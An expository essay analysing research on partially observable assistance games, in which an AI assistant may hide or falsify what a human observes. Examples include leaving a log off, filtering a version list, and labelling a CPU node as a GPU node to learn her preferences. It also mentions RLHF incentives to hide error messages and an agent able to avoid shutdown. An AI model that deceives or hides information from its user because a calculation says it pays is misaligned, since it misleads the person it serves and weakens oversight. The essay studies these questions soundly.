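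*Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010) compares signals in games of this kind by the highest payoff that a solution of the game can reach with them. Its results cover ordinary Nash equilibria and several kinds of equilibrium in which the players' signals also help them coordinate. Scarsini and colleagues proved a result for a wider class of games, where a single payoff profile is best for every player under the richer information. That profile is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium under coarser information gives any player more.

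These results concern the best equilibrium, but players may settle on a worse one. With a better map, for example, the two friends might still meet at the station instead of the café. Bassan and colleagues found that players can have reason to refuse information even in coordination games. The theorems for assistance games are limited in the same way because they concern optimal policy pairs.

Emmons and colleagues also point out that the earlier results cover only single-step games in which everyone moves at once. In a partially observable assistance game, play continues over time, and the assistant may hide something from the human because of what it alone has observed. They therefore had to define what counts as hiding.

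### Interference by a single action

Their first definition looks at one action at a time. Under Definition 3.2, an assistant's action b′ interferes with the human's observations if the assistant had another action b that meets two conditions:

- b and b′ have the same effect on the next state and on immediate reward;
- whatever the human does at that step, b gives her a strictly more informative observation of the state than b′ does.

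b is more informative than b′ in Blackwell's sense if some rule F, possibly involving chance, turns the observation she gets under b into the one she would have got under b′, and no rule does the reverse. F must be the same in every state, because she has to be able to apply it without knowing which state she is in.

Under the first condition, an action does not count as interference if the assistant had a practical reason for it. If the assistant unplugs the kitchen display to plug in the kettle, the human sees less but also gets hot water, so unplugging the display is not equivalent to leaving it plugged in. A policy interferes at the action level if there is any history after which it might take an interfering action.

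Emmons and colleagues list some flaws in the definition that they consider minor. The definition ignores what the human already knows, so an assistant that hides her computer's operating system version can count as interfering even if she just read it and it can't have changed. It also depends on things she would never do. If she could shut her eyes, she would learn nothing under either action while they were shut. The definition requires b to be more informative whatever she does, so b′ would no longer count as interference. Emmons and colleagues suggest that a better definition might assume she is somewhat rational, but they see no obvious way to decide how rational.

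### Turning the log back on

In one example, an assistant has to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics chips, on a remote machine where logging is switched off. The installation succeeds half the time. The assistant can install it without a log, so the human sees nothing, or switch logging on first, so she sees whether it worked. She then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. Not running it earns 0.

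Without the log, running the experiment would earn 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. With the log, she runs it only if the installation succeeded, and earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging on, even though half the time she will learn from the log that the assistant's installation failed. Leaving logging off would be interference, because both actions are equally likely to install CUDA and ignoring a log is equivalent to having an empty one.

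The value of the log depends on how uncertain she is. If the installation succeeds with probability p, her expected payoff is p with the log and the larger of 0 and 3p − 2 without it. The log is therefore worth p when p is at most 2/3, and 2(1 − p) above that. It is worth most at p = 2/3, where, without it, she would be indifferent between running the experiment and not. At p = 0.9 she would run the experiment anyway, and the log is worth only 0.2 because it only spares her the occasional failure.

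Emmons and colleagues contrast this assistant with systems trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which learn from people's judgements of their output. Earlier research showed that this training can give a system an incentive to hide error messages.

### When the assistant has no private information

The logging example illustrates Theorem 4.2. Suppose the assistant has no private information, meaning the human could work out everything it observes from her own observations. Then the game has an optimal policy pair in which the assistant never interferes at the action level and the human observes naively. The human may know far more than the assistant, including her own preferences.

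The proof starts from any optimal pair of policies in which neither player randomises. Such a pair always exists, because two players with the same reward never need to randomise. The proof then replaces each interfering action the assistant would have taken with its more informative equivalent.

The human can adjust to match because she knows everything the assistant has observed and its policy is deterministic, so she can tell when it would have interfered and which action it would have taken. At those moments she applies F to her actual observation, which produces an observation just like the one she would have had under interference. She then acts on it and remembers it in place of the real one. Both players therefore act with the same probabilities as before. Since the replacement actions also have the same effects on the state and on reward, the new pair of policies has the same expected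 reward as the old pair and is also optimal.

If F involves chance, she also has to remember how it came out. For example, if she tosses a coin at breakfast and tells herself that the beans are stale, she can't toss it again at lunch. The formal model doesn't let her keep a private record of these outcomes, because her policy can depend only on what she has actually seen and done. Emmons and colleagues proved that she doesn't need one. At each step, she works out from her own history how likely each possible record would have been, and randomises her action accordingly.

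The theorem guarantees that at least one optimal pair involves no interference, but other optimal pairs may involve it. For example, an assistant that hides a fact with no bearing on any decision is interfering, but the pair does no worse as a result.

### Hiding versions that will not work

The proof fails if the assistant knows something that the human doesn't. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, the human asks her computer for a list of available CUDA versions. Only some of the ten versions are available, and only some of those are compatible with her other software. The assistant knows which are compatible, but she doesn't. Before she sees the list, the assistant can remove any of the versions, which gives it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible actions. Only one of these, removing nothing, does not interfere. She then tries to install one version, and the pair earns 1 if it is available and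 compatible and 0 otherwise.

The assistant does best by removing the incompatible versions. If versions 3, 7 and 9 are available but only 7 is compatible, the human sees only version 7 and installs it. She can pick any version on the shortened list and be sure of earning 1. If the assistant removes nothing, she has to guess among the available versions. When every combination with at least one usable version is equally likely, as Emmons and colleagues assume, her guess succeeds only about 53 per cent of the time. Every optimal pair in this game therefore involves interference at the action level.

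She needs no secret code to benefit, because she takes the list at face value and picks something on it, just as she would if the assistant never removed anything. If the assistant could tell her which versions work, it would have no need to hide the others. The proof of Theorem 4.2 requires that she be able to reproduce the shortened list from the full one. If the assistant can't tell her which versions work, she can't do this, because she doesn't know which ones are incompatible.

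### Interference by a whole policy

Under Definition 3.2, the assistant deprives her of information even though it has just shown her which version to install, because the definition applies to each action alone. If she knew only that the assistant had removed versions 3 and 9, but not why, she would have learned less than from the full list. But if she knows that it always removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can also infer from the shortened list that version 7 is compatible.

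Definition 4.6 therefore compares rules for choosing actions. An assistant's policy interferes at the policy level if, at some step, the assistant could have followed a different rule that had the same effect on the state and on immediate reward but gave the human more information about the state, whatever policy she followed. The comparison assumes she knows the assistant's rule in each case.

By this standard, removing the incompatible versions is not interference, because neither list is a garbling of the other. A human who knows the rule can't turn the full list into the shortened one. She also can't recover the full list from the shortened one, which doesn't show whether an incompatible version was available.

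Emmons and colleagues also describe a crude thermometer. In cold weather it shows a random number between −20 and 0, and in warm weather a random number between 0 and 40. The assistant has better evidence about the temperature and can set the display to any number. The single action of setting it to 25 destroys information, because the display would then read 25 in any weather. But if the assistant always sets the display to its best estimate, the human learns more than she would from the original reading.

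A policy can also interfere by not acting. If the assistant knows that a door is locked and tries the handle where the human can see it, she learns that the door is locked. Trying the handle changes nothing else, so under Definition 4.6 an assistant that doesn't try it is interfering with her observations. Few people would call that hiding something, so the technical term is much broader than the everyday one.

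### Why no policy has to interfere

By Theorem 4.7, every partially observable assistance game, including those in which the assistant has private information, has an optimal policy pair in which the assistant does not interfere at the policy level. Emmons and colleagues regard this as an extension of the classic one-person result to cooperation between several players. The version list is consistent with the theorem, since the optimal assistant there interferes at the action level but not at the policy level.

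In the proof, the assistant again sends the richer signal and the human garbles it. One new difficulty is that the assistant can mix its actions in any proportion, so it may have infinitely many rules to choose from. For every rule there might be a more informative one, in which case no rule would be free of interference.

Emmons and colleagues avoid this by measuring the human's remaining uncertainty as the entropy of her beliefs, −Σ P(s) log P(s), summed over the states. In base 2, this is one bit when the beans are equally likely to be fresh or stale, about 0.72 bits after a report that is right four times in five, and zero once she has read the stamp. A strictly more informative signal always leaves her with lower entropy on average.

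At each step of the game, the proof then selects, from all the assistant's rules that are part of some optimal way to continue, the one that leaves the human with the lowest expected entropy. A lowest value exists because these rules form a closed and bounded set and expected entropy varies continuously over it. No other rule in the set can be more informative than the selected one, since it would then have lower entropy. No equivalent rule outside the set can be more informative either. If one were, the assistant could follow it while the human garbled what she saw and acted as before, and the pair would do just as well. The rule would then be part of an optimal continuation, so it would already be in the set.

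### What the human has to be willing to do

In a one-person decision, nobody would actually garble a good signal. The woman with the tin reads the stamp and acts on it. Her imitating someone less informed is only a step in the proof that she can't do worse. In an assistance game, she may really have to act as if she had seen less, because the assistant learns from her choices.

Suppose that with a vague label she would have taken the cup on the left, and the assistant would have learned something useful from seeing her take it. With a precise label, she knows she would enjoy the cup on the right more. She may still have to take the left cup for the pair to do as well as they would have with the vague label. She is no worse off than she would have been with the vague label, because the left cup holds the same coffee whatever the label says, but she now knows what she is giving up.

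An optimal human gives up the better cup if the assistant's later help is worth more to her. She also has to work out what she would have seen and done under the vague label, and the assistant has to expect her to act on it. The proof fails for a naive human, who takes the cup on the right.

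## Why an assistant may show a naive human a false choice

A naive human who takes the cup on the right gets better coffee, but her assistant learns less than if she had taken the one on the left. The assistant can sometimes avoid this loss of information by changing what she sees. Emmons and colleagues show how in Example 5.1, where a woman is about to run a job on a cluster of linked computers, or nodes.

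She can choose a GPU node, which has graphics chips for heavy parallel computation, or a CPU node, which relies on an ordinary Intel or AMD processor. She cares a lot about the type of node and a little about the brand of processor. The assistant knows neither preference. It sees which node she picks and must later pick a GPU or CPU node for another of her jobs.

There are four possible states. In two of them, she has a GPU node and a CPU node, in either order. In the other two, she has two CPU nodes, one Intel and one AMD, in either order. By default, she sees an accurate description of both nodes. The assistant can switch on a filter that makes one node look like a GPU node only when both are CPU nodes, so it doesn't need to know in advance whether they are.

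The payoffs in the paper's appendix leave the human indifferent between some nodes, so this example adjusts them to make the arithmetic clearer. The payoffs here are 4 for a node of the type she favours, 1 more for a CPU of the brand she favours, and 10 if the assistant later picks the right type. At the start, the assistant thinks she is equally likely to favour either type and either brand, and that the two preferences are unrelated.

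If one node really is a GPU node, the human picks the type she prefers and the assistant learns her preference, so it has no reason to interfere. It has a reason to interfere only when both are CPU nodes.

### Two CPU nodes

A GPU user favours GPU nodes, and a CPU user favours CPU nodes. When both nodes are CPU nodes, a CPU user gets the 4 for type whichever she picks, and a GPU user never gets it. Her choice can't affect this part of the payoff, so the totals exclude it.

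Suppose first that the human is naive and the display is accurate. She picks the brand she likes and gets a payoff of 1. GPU users and CPU users pick the Intel node equally often, so the assistant learns nothing about her type. It has to guess later, which gives an expected payoff of 5, for a total of 6.

Now suppose the filter makes the Intel node look like a GPU node. A GPU user takes it, because it seems to offer 4 and a CPU node would give her at most 1. A CPU user takes the other node, which gives her at least 4. Both nodes are still CPU nodes, and she gets the brand she likes half the time, so her choice is worth 0.5 on average. But the assistant now knows her type and earns the full 10 later, for a total of 10.5.

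The human and the assistant can also earn 10.5 with an accurate display if they have agreed on a code. She might, for example, take the Intel node if she is a GPU user and the AMD node if she is a CPU user, regardless of which brand she prefers. If she could instead tell the assistant her type without losing any reward, she would take her favourite brand and the pair would earn 11.

| Human | Display | Brand now | Type later | Total |
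|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Accurate | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Naive | Shows one node as a GPU node | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Signals her type by an agreed code | Accurate | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Sends a free message | Accurate | 1 | 10 | 11 |

Without a message, no pair can earn more than 10.5 here. The human has only two nodes to choose between, so if her choice always reveals her type, it can't also follow her taste in brands. The naive human and the filter earn 10.5 without having agreed on anything.

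If the assistant hid the nodes' specifications instead, the human would pick at random and get 0.5 on average, and the assistant would learn nothing and expect 5. Their total would be 5.5, less than with the accurate display. The false display does better because it offers her a choice between types.

### When the disguise pays

The same comparison gives a general rule. Let w be the value of the right brand, and let p be the assistant's probability that she is a GPU user. Suppose the assistant will later make n decisions about node type, each worth L if right and nothing if wrong. The assistant still has no idea which brand she likes.

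With the accurate display, she gets w, and the assistant picks the more likely type every time. The pair expects

w + nL × max(p, 1 − p).

With the disguise, she gets the right brand half the time and the assistant always picks the right type. The pair expects

w/2 + nL.

The disguise therefore pays when

nL × min(p, 1 − p) > w/2.

The left side is what the pair expects to lose later if the assistant doesn't know her type. The right side is what she expects to lose now by not choosing her brand. In the example, these are 5 and 0.5. If the assistant were 96 per cent sure of her type, the left side would be 0.4 and the assistant should leave the display alone. If it were equally sure but there were ten later jobs instead of one, the left side would be 4 and the disguise would be worthwhile again.

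The rule also requires her preference between types to be strong enough to show in her choice. Suppose the display still names the brand of the other node, and the right brand is worth 5 to her instead of 1. A GPU user who sees that the CPU node is her favourite brand would then choose it over the apparent GPU node, and the assistant would mistake her for a CPU user.

The expected loss of w/2 falls if the assistant knows something about her taste in brands. Suppose it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance she is a GPU user and, independently, an 80 per cent chance she likes Intel. It should then disguise the Intel node, because she will probably take the apparent GPU node and probably like the processor inside. She gets her favourite brand with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, so her expected loss is 0.38w instead of 0.5w.

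A disguise gains less if her two preferences are correlated. Suppose that 80 per cent of GPU users like Intel and 80 per cent of CPU users like AMD, with the original payoffs and even odds on her type. With the accurate display, the assistant can infer her type from her choice of brand with 80 per cent accuracy, and the pair earns 1 + 8 = 9. If the assistant disguises the Intel node, she gets the brand she likes 80 per cent of the time and the pair earns 10.8. The disguise is still better, but its advantage falls from 4.5 to 1.8.

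The factor n applies when the assistant never finds out how well its decisions turned out. In the repeated game studied by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the assistant sees the reward after every round. If it could do so here, it would learn her type from the first later job and get all the others right. With the accurate display, the pair would then lose only L × min(p, 1 − p) on average, however many jobs followed. For example, if there are twenty later jobs worth 10 each and the assistant is 97 per cent sure of her type, the accurate display without feedback leads to an average loss of 6 from later mistakes, so the disguise is better. With feedback, the average loss is only 0.3, which is less than the 0.5 she loses now under the disguise. Feedback would help less if her preferences changed between jobs, as they can in the repeated game.

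The assistant might also be able to wait. If she will choose between a real GPU node and a real CPU node tomorrow, before the assistant has to pick anything for her, it will learn her type from that choice. A disguise today would then leave her 0.5 worse off with no benefit.

### What the true display is worth

The accurate display has one value for her present choice and another for the pair. Compared with the disguise, it raises what she gets from her present choice from w/2 to w, so it is worth +w/2 to that choice. For the pair, it is worth

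w/2 − nL × min(p, 1 − p),

which is negative whenever the disguise pays. In the example, the accurate display is worth +0.5 to her present choice and −4.5 to the pair. If all four states are equally likely, the filter makes a difference only half the time, so a display that is always accurate costs the pair 2.25 on average.

With an accurate display, the human picks the better of the two nodes, as a lone decision maker should. The pair does worse because her choice is also the assistant's only evidence about her, and a more accurate display makes that choice depend on something the assistant doesn't need to know.

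The human loses because her assistant, which is trying to pick the node she would want, lacks the evidence to do so when the display is accurate. The second of the two firms, by contrast, loses because somebody takes advantage of what it knows.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) studied an AI agent that can avoid shutdown or let a human switch it off, where the two may have different information. They found that in optimal play, more information or more communication never lowers their shared payoff. Partial observation alone therefore does not give information a negative value. In the node example, the negative value comes from how the human chooses.

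### Proposition 5.2

Emmons and colleagues use the node example to prove their Proposition 5.2. It states that there is a partially observable assistance game with these two properties:

- In every optimal policy pair, either the human does not act naively, or the assistant interferes with her observations at both the action level and the policy level, or both.
- There is an optimal policy pair in which the human acts naively and the assistant interferes at both levels.

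According to the proposition, such a game exists even if the assistant has no private information, and even if it can send the human any message.

The proof follows from the totals in the table. To earn the maximum, the assistant has to learn the human's type, so her choice has to depend on it when both nodes are CPU nodes. A naive human who sees an accurate display chooses by brand instead. An optimal pair therefore needs a non-naive human or an inaccurate display. The naive human with the filter also earns the maximum, which proves the second property.

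The filter interferes at the policy level as well as the action level. Unlike the shortened list of CUDA versions, it hides information without giving the human any new information. Suppose the four states are equally likely and the filter always disguises the Intel node. If she sees a GPU node on the left and a CPU node on the right, the display may be accurate, or the left node may be a disguised Intel node. Even if she knows the filter's rule, she is left with one bit of uncertainty that an accurate display would have removed.

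The disguise gives the assistant new information about the human. Both definitions of interference concern only what the human can learn about the state of the world, so a display that is purely a loss by those definitions can still be the best one for the pair.

### The step she will not take

Proposition 5.2 is consistent with Theorem 4.2, which guarantees an optimal pair without interference at the action level whenever the assistant has no private information. The assistant has none here, and the pair that uses the agreed code is such a pair.

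That code follows directly from the proof of Theorem 4.2. The naive human and the filter together earn 10.5, and the proof can start from this pair. It then replaces the filter with the accurate display, so she sees an Intel node on the left and an AMD node on the right. She has to work out what the filter would have shown her, a GPU node on the left and a CPU node on the right, and act as though she had seen that. A GPU user therefore takes the Intel node and a CPU user takes the AMD node, as the code requires. These are the choices she would make with the filter, so the code earns the same total.

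A naive human can work out what the filter would have shown, but she fails to act on it. Suppose she is a GPU user who likes AMD. The proof requires her to take the Intel node, but she can see that the AMD node gives her 1 more. Her choice doesn't change the state of the world, so if she acts naively she takes the AMD node, and the assistant can't distinguish her from a CPU user who also likes AMD. Half of all possible users face this conflict between the code and their favourite brand.

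The filter removes the conflict because she doesn't know that both options are CPU nodes, so she never has to take one that looks worse to her. She still loses 0.5 on average, as she would under the code, but she doesn't have to agree to the loss.

A human who thinks about how the assistant will interpret her choice may not find the code either. The chain of imagined players from the block game starts with a naive human and a robot that assumes she is naive. That robot learns only her brand from her choice, so it is equally likely to pick the right type later whichever node she takes. The next human in the chain foresees this and has nothing to gain by giving up her favourite brand. She therefore chooses as the naive human does, and further steps in the chain change nothing. The pair would have to agree on the code in some other way, which supports the view of Emmons and colleagues that such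 strategies are implausible.

The chain does reach a code if the two preferences are correlated. When 80 per cent of GPU users like Intel and 80 per cent of CPU users like AMD, even a robot that assumes the human is naive will treat an Intel choice as a sign that she is a GPU user. A GPU user who likes AMD then does better by taking the Intel node, because she gives up 1 now to gain 10 later. If everybody reasons this way, the pair earns 10.8, as much as with the filter. They need no prior agreement, because people's tastes already link Intel with GPU nodes. But the human has to be willing to take the brand she likes less, which a naive human won't do.

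### Why the assistant's messages do not help

In the game with the CUDA versions, the assistant could have solved the problem by sending the human a message. Emmons and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.5 that if the assistant can send the human unlimited messages, there is always an optimal policy pair in which the assistant doesn't interfere at the action level.

In the node game, the human already knows the missing fact, which is her type. The assistant could send her a message explaining the code and how much better it could serve her if she followed the code. Even if she understood and believed the message, a naive human would still take the brand she likes, because Definition 3.7 restricts what she does regardless of what she knows about the assistant's plans.

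Theorem 4.5 still applies to this game. It guarantees an optimal pair in which the human observes naively, but it doesn't guarantee that she also acts naively. In the node game without interference, she has to follow a code even when it conflicts with her taste in brands, and the assistant's messages can't change that.

The assistant could also send a message admitting that one of the labels is false. The human would then know that both nodes are CPU nodes and pick by brand again, so the false label would no longer affect her choice.

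A message from her to the assistant does help. It raises the pair's total to 11 and removes the need for a disguise, provided that asking and answering reduce that total by less than 0.5.

### Questions in the form of actions

Emmons and colleagues describe this kind of interference as a way to query the human's preferences. A preference query is anything the assistant does, verbal or not, so that the human's response will reveal what she wants. In the node example, the assistant queries the human by showing her a false label, and she responds by making a choice.

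Earlier work on robots also used actions to learn what people want, but without false displays. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) describes a robot that chooses actions from which it expects to learn most, through a person's response, about the rewards she is pursuing. It weighs this information against the reward it expects to earn for her under its current estimate of what she wants.

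*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) used a similar rule as a baseline. At each step, the robot looks for an action that reduces its uncertainty about the person's goal and serves the goal it considers most likely. It takes that action, lets the person respond, updates its beliefs and plans again. According to the paper, this method can make a robot spend too long exploring states it is uncertain about, even when they are unlikely to reveal the person's goal.

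The node game shows why an assistant should not simply try to learn as much as possible about a person. At first it doesn't know her type or her brand, each of which is one bit of information. Her choice reveals her brand if the assistant uses the accurate display, and her type if it uses the disguise. Either way, the assistant gains one bit about her preferences, so a rule that counted only bits would rate the two displays equally. But the assistant will never have to choose a brand for her, and the disguise earns the pair 4.5 more than the accurate display.

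The robots in these papers change the person's real situation, and she responds to that change. The fake door test is a closer everyday counterpart to the disguised node. Ministry of Testing, a website for software testers, describes it as a way to measure interest in a feature before anyone builds it. The team might put a button for the feature on its website and count the clicks. Anyone who clicks reaches a page explaining that the feature is still in development. As with the disguised node, people reveal what they want by choosing an option that doesn't exist. But they waste only a click and learn the truth immediately, while the woman in the node game never learns that her GPU node was a CPU node.

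### How far the result reaches

Proposition 5.2 proves that in some games a naive human's assistant has to interfere to reach the best possible result, but it doesn't show that such games are common. Emmons and colleagues ran no experiment on preference queries. In the game they simulated, the assistant doesn't need to learn the human's preferences, and they leave games where it does to future work.

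Research on groups suggests that the underlying mechanism is not rare. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has a private hint about whether adopting it is a good idea and can see the earlier choices. Once the first two people have made the same choice, everyone after them does best to copy it and ignore their own hint, so their choices reveal nothing new. If each private hint is right 70 per cent of the time, people late in the line choose correctly about 75 per cent of the time. But if an official announcement gives everyone an additional, very slightly more reliable hint before anyone chooses, they all follow it and are right only just over 70 per cent of the time.

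The announcement would help a person deciding alone, but in a line of people it does harm because it stops the early choices from revealing private hints to those who come later. The accurate display in the node game does harm in the same way, by making the woman's choice less informative about her type. She is also the one harmed when she ignores the effect of her choice, because she gets the wrong node later, whereas in the line the harm falls mostly on people other than those making the choices.

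Slivkins (2024), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, considers a well-meaning planner who wants people to try new options for the benefit of those who come after them. For example, suppose one restaurant is worth either 0.8 or 0.4, with equal probability, and a second is worth 0.5 on average. The first visitor goes to the first restaurant, which is worth 0.6 on average, and tells the planner how good it was. If the planner publishes everything, the next visitor tries the second restaurant only if the first restaurant is worth 0.4. If it is worth 0.8, nobody ever tries the second, even though it might be better still.

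The planner can do better by giving only a recommendation. It sends the next visitor to the second restaurant whenever the first is worth 0.4, and also just under a third of the time when the first is worth 0.8. A visitor who hears this recommendation expects the first restaurant to be worth slightly less than 0.5, so she follows the advice. The second restaurant now gets a visit nearly two-thirds of the time. Slivkins concludes that the planner must not reveal all it knows to people who choose only for themselves.

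These parallels support only part of the case for the disguised node. In both, full information harms a group whose members ignore what others could learn from their choices. But Slivkins's planner only withholds information. The visitors know the policy it follows, and its recommendation is good advice given what they know. The assistant in the node game describes a node falsely, which works only if the human believes the description.

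The value of the disguise also depends on the human having no other option. Suppose she can refuse both nodes and run the job on her own laptop, which is worth 2 to her whatever her type. The totals must then include the 4 for type, because refusing affects whether she gets it. If the display accurately shows two CPU nodes, a GPU user would get at most 1 from either, so she uses her laptop. A CPU user takes the node with her favourite brand, which gives her 5. The assistant can then tell the two types apart without the disguise, and the human and assistant together earn 13.5 on average.

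If the assistant disguises a node anyway, a GPU user turns down the laptop for what looks like a GPU node and gets a CPU node, worth 0.5 to her on average. A CPU user gets 4.5. The assistant learns the user's type, as it would have with the accurate display, but the pair earns only 12.5. Without the laptop, the pair would have earned the same 12.5 with the disguise and only 8 with the accurate display. Adding the laptop therefore changes the value of the accurate display, relative to the disguise, from −4.5 to +1, although the human is equally naive in both cases.

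## Learning preferences by asking, by talking and by offering real options

An assistant that needs to know whether a woman prefers GPU nodes can ask her, offer her a real GPU node, or work out a code with her over time. Each of these methods has drawbacks, and mislabeling a node is worth considering only if its drawbacks are smaller.

### When messages are free

In Theorem 5.3, Emmons and colleagues state that if the human and the assistant can exchange unlimited free messages, at least one optimal policy pair has a naive human and an assistant that does not interfere at either the action level or the policy level. The result extends Theorem 4.5, in which only the assistant can send messages.

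The proof of Theorem 4.5 starts from an optimal pair of deterministic policies. The new assistant tells the human everything it observes and replaces each interfering action with its more informative equivalent. Because the old assistant's policy was deterministic, the human can work out from these messages what it would have done. As in the proof of Theorem 4.2, she then garbles her observations to match what she would have seen with the old assistant, and acts as before. That earlier proof failed when the assistant had private information, but here the messages share that information with her.

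Theorem 5.3 covers the case where the human can also send messages. The paper gives no separate proof, but the main idea is that if she tells the assistant her preferences and everything she observes, her choices no longer have to convey any of it. A choice that leaves the state unchanged then matters only for its immediate reward, so her favourite option is also the best one for the pair. This is how a free message raised the total to 11 in the node game.

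This argument assumes that the human never needs to take an action to learn about the world. Taken literally, Definition 3.7 does not allow a naive human to give up reward to look something up. The theorem therefore fails in games where looking is worth the lost reward and the assistant cannot do it for her.

Sharing all private information also makes a game easier to solve. The game becomes a problem for a single decision maker with a partial view of the world. That problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is probably easier than the original, which is NEXP-hard. But Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that real messages take time and effort, and that people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other.

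### What a question costs

Suppose that asking one question and getits answer reduces the pair's payoff by c. If the assistant knew her type from the start, their highest possible payoff in the node game would be w + nL, with w for the right brand now and L for the right type in each of the n later jobs. Each approach falls short of that maximum by a different amount.

| Approach | Expected shortfall |
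|---|---|
| Ask her type | c |
| Disguise one of the CPU nodes | w/2 |
| Show both nodes accurately and ask nothing | nL × min(p, 1 − p) |

The assistant should choose the approach with the smallest shortfall, so the disguise beats the question only if c exceeds w/2. In the example, w/2 is 0.5, and putting a single later job on the right type of node is worth 10. The false label is therefore better only if answering "GPU or CPU?" reduces her utility by more than a twentieth of the value of placing one later job correctly.

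Emmons and colleagues anticipate the objection that the assistant could just ask. They accept it for a single decision, but reply that their assistant has many decisions to make and that asking every time would be "cumbersome". In their model, however, the human's preferences stay fixed throughout the game, so she has to say only once that she is a GPU user, and the assistant can use that answer for every later job. A larger n makes it more valuable to know her type, but doesn't make the disguise a better way to learn it than asking. If her preferences changed between jobs, the assistant would need a new disguise as often as a new answer.

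The reply looks stronger when her preferences have many parts. The assistant might need to know how she feels about memory, price, location and software as well as the type of node. Suppose it must learn d unrelated two-way preferences, and each question settles one and lowers her utility by c, for a total of dc. A choice between two nodes has only two possible outcomes, so it can settle at most one two-way preference. The assistant would need at least d disguises, and if each lowered her utility by w/2, the comparison would again be between c and w/2. Talking has a further advantage because she can describe several preferences in one sentence. The disguise is better only if she minds being interrupted more than she minds losing her choice of brand.

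### Assistants that weigh their questions

With many possible questions, an assistant has to decide which are worth asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, gave language models a rule for this:

net value of question q = value of information of q − c.

The model first assigns probabilities to the things the user might want. For each candidate question, it considers every possible answer, updates its probabilities and calculates how much the answer would improve its final decision on average. It then asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive net value.

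Dong and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. The model had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1 in one task, and diagnose one of 15 diseases for a reward of 10 in another. In the third, it saw five of a user's past flight choices and had to predict which of three new flights, each with eight features, the user would prefer. The fourth was online shopping, with details such as size and colour removed from the request. The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. Dong and colleagues had tuned both for each task and each penalty for asking a question.

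The rule did less well when the penalty for each question was high. In a test with Gemini that combined animals and diseases, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative when the penalty was 0.05. At 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, below the 0 it would have scored by asking nothing. An assistant with accurate beliefs asks only when it expects to gain, so on average it should not do worse than one that asks nothing. The model had therefore probably overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues also found that its probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

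*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to a version of the assistance game played through conversation. Its method, REVOIR, asks a question only if the expected value of asking, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds that of acting immediately. In one test, REVOIR planned meals for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. It was given some users' profiles as examples, and satisfied 59 per cent of those users' preferences and 56 per cent of new users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about 6 points higher than an assistant that always asked.

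In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, two other methods chose clarifying questions to reduce uncertainty, whether or not it affected the answer. With GPT-5.4-mini, they came close to REVOIR's accuracy but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. A rule that counted only bits of information had the same weakness in the node game.

In a version of the same test where the user could correct a wrong answer, a small model using REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer questions and corrections combined, while every other method needed more. The assistant can learn as much from a correction as from an answer, and the user needs to correct it only when it guesses wrong. In the node game, suppose she could move a misplaced job at a loss of k. Guessing her type and waiting for a correction would then lead to an average loss of k × min(p, 1 − p). At even odds, this is smaller than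 c, the loss from asking, whenever k is less than 2c.

These results are limited because Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used language models to play the users, and because the experimenters in both studies set the penalty for asking a question instead of measuring how much people mind answering. Both methods also look only one question ahead. *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2012), on choosing which products to ask a user to rate, warned that this shortcut can lead a system to make poor choices. For example, suppose she wants a GPU node if exactly one of two facts is true, and each has a 50% chance of being true. Either answer alone leaves the odds even, so the assistant expects to gain nothing from either question and asks neither. The two answers together would have raised its expected reward from 5 to 10.

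### A tray of real options

The assistant can also learn without words, by offering real options and seeing which one she takes. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) proves that, under general conditions, if she picks her favourite without error, the best set of k options to recommend is also the best set of k options to learn from. In that case, the assistant doesn't have to offer her a worse set of options to learn more about her preferences.

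For example, an assistant can put two of three drinks on a tray today and will have to bring her a single drink tomorrow. It thinks she belongs to one of three groups:

| Group | Probability | Dark roast | Light roast | Tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers dark roast | 30% | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Prefers light roast | 30% | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Prefers tea | 40% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If it could offer only one drink, either roast would be worth 5.4 to her on average and tea would be worth 4. But a tray with both roasts is worth only 6, because it has nothing for a tea drinker, while a tray with dark roast and tea is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.4 × 10 = 9.4.

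The assistant also learns more from the second tray. Tomorrow it brings her whichever drink she took, the tea or the dark roast, and that drink is again worth 9.4 on average. After the tray with two roasts, its best option is to bring the roast she took, which is worth 6 because a tea drinker would have taken one of the roasts at random.

The general proof compares two values of a tray S:

value as an offer = E[max u(x; θ)], where x ranges over the options on the tray;

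value as a question = Σ P(x | S) × max E[u(y; θ) | she took x], where the sum runs over the options on the tray and y ranges over everything the assistant could bring her later.

Using a tray as a question is worth at least as much as using it as an offer, because the assistant can always bring her the same thing she took. Suppose we replace each option x on any tray with whatever the assistant would bring her after seeing her take x. If she would have taken x from the old tray, she will find its replacement on the new one, and perhaps something she likes even more. Using the new tray as an offer is therefore worth at least as much as using the old one as a question. So no tray is worth more as a question than the best tray is as an offer, and that best tray is worth at least as much when used as a question.

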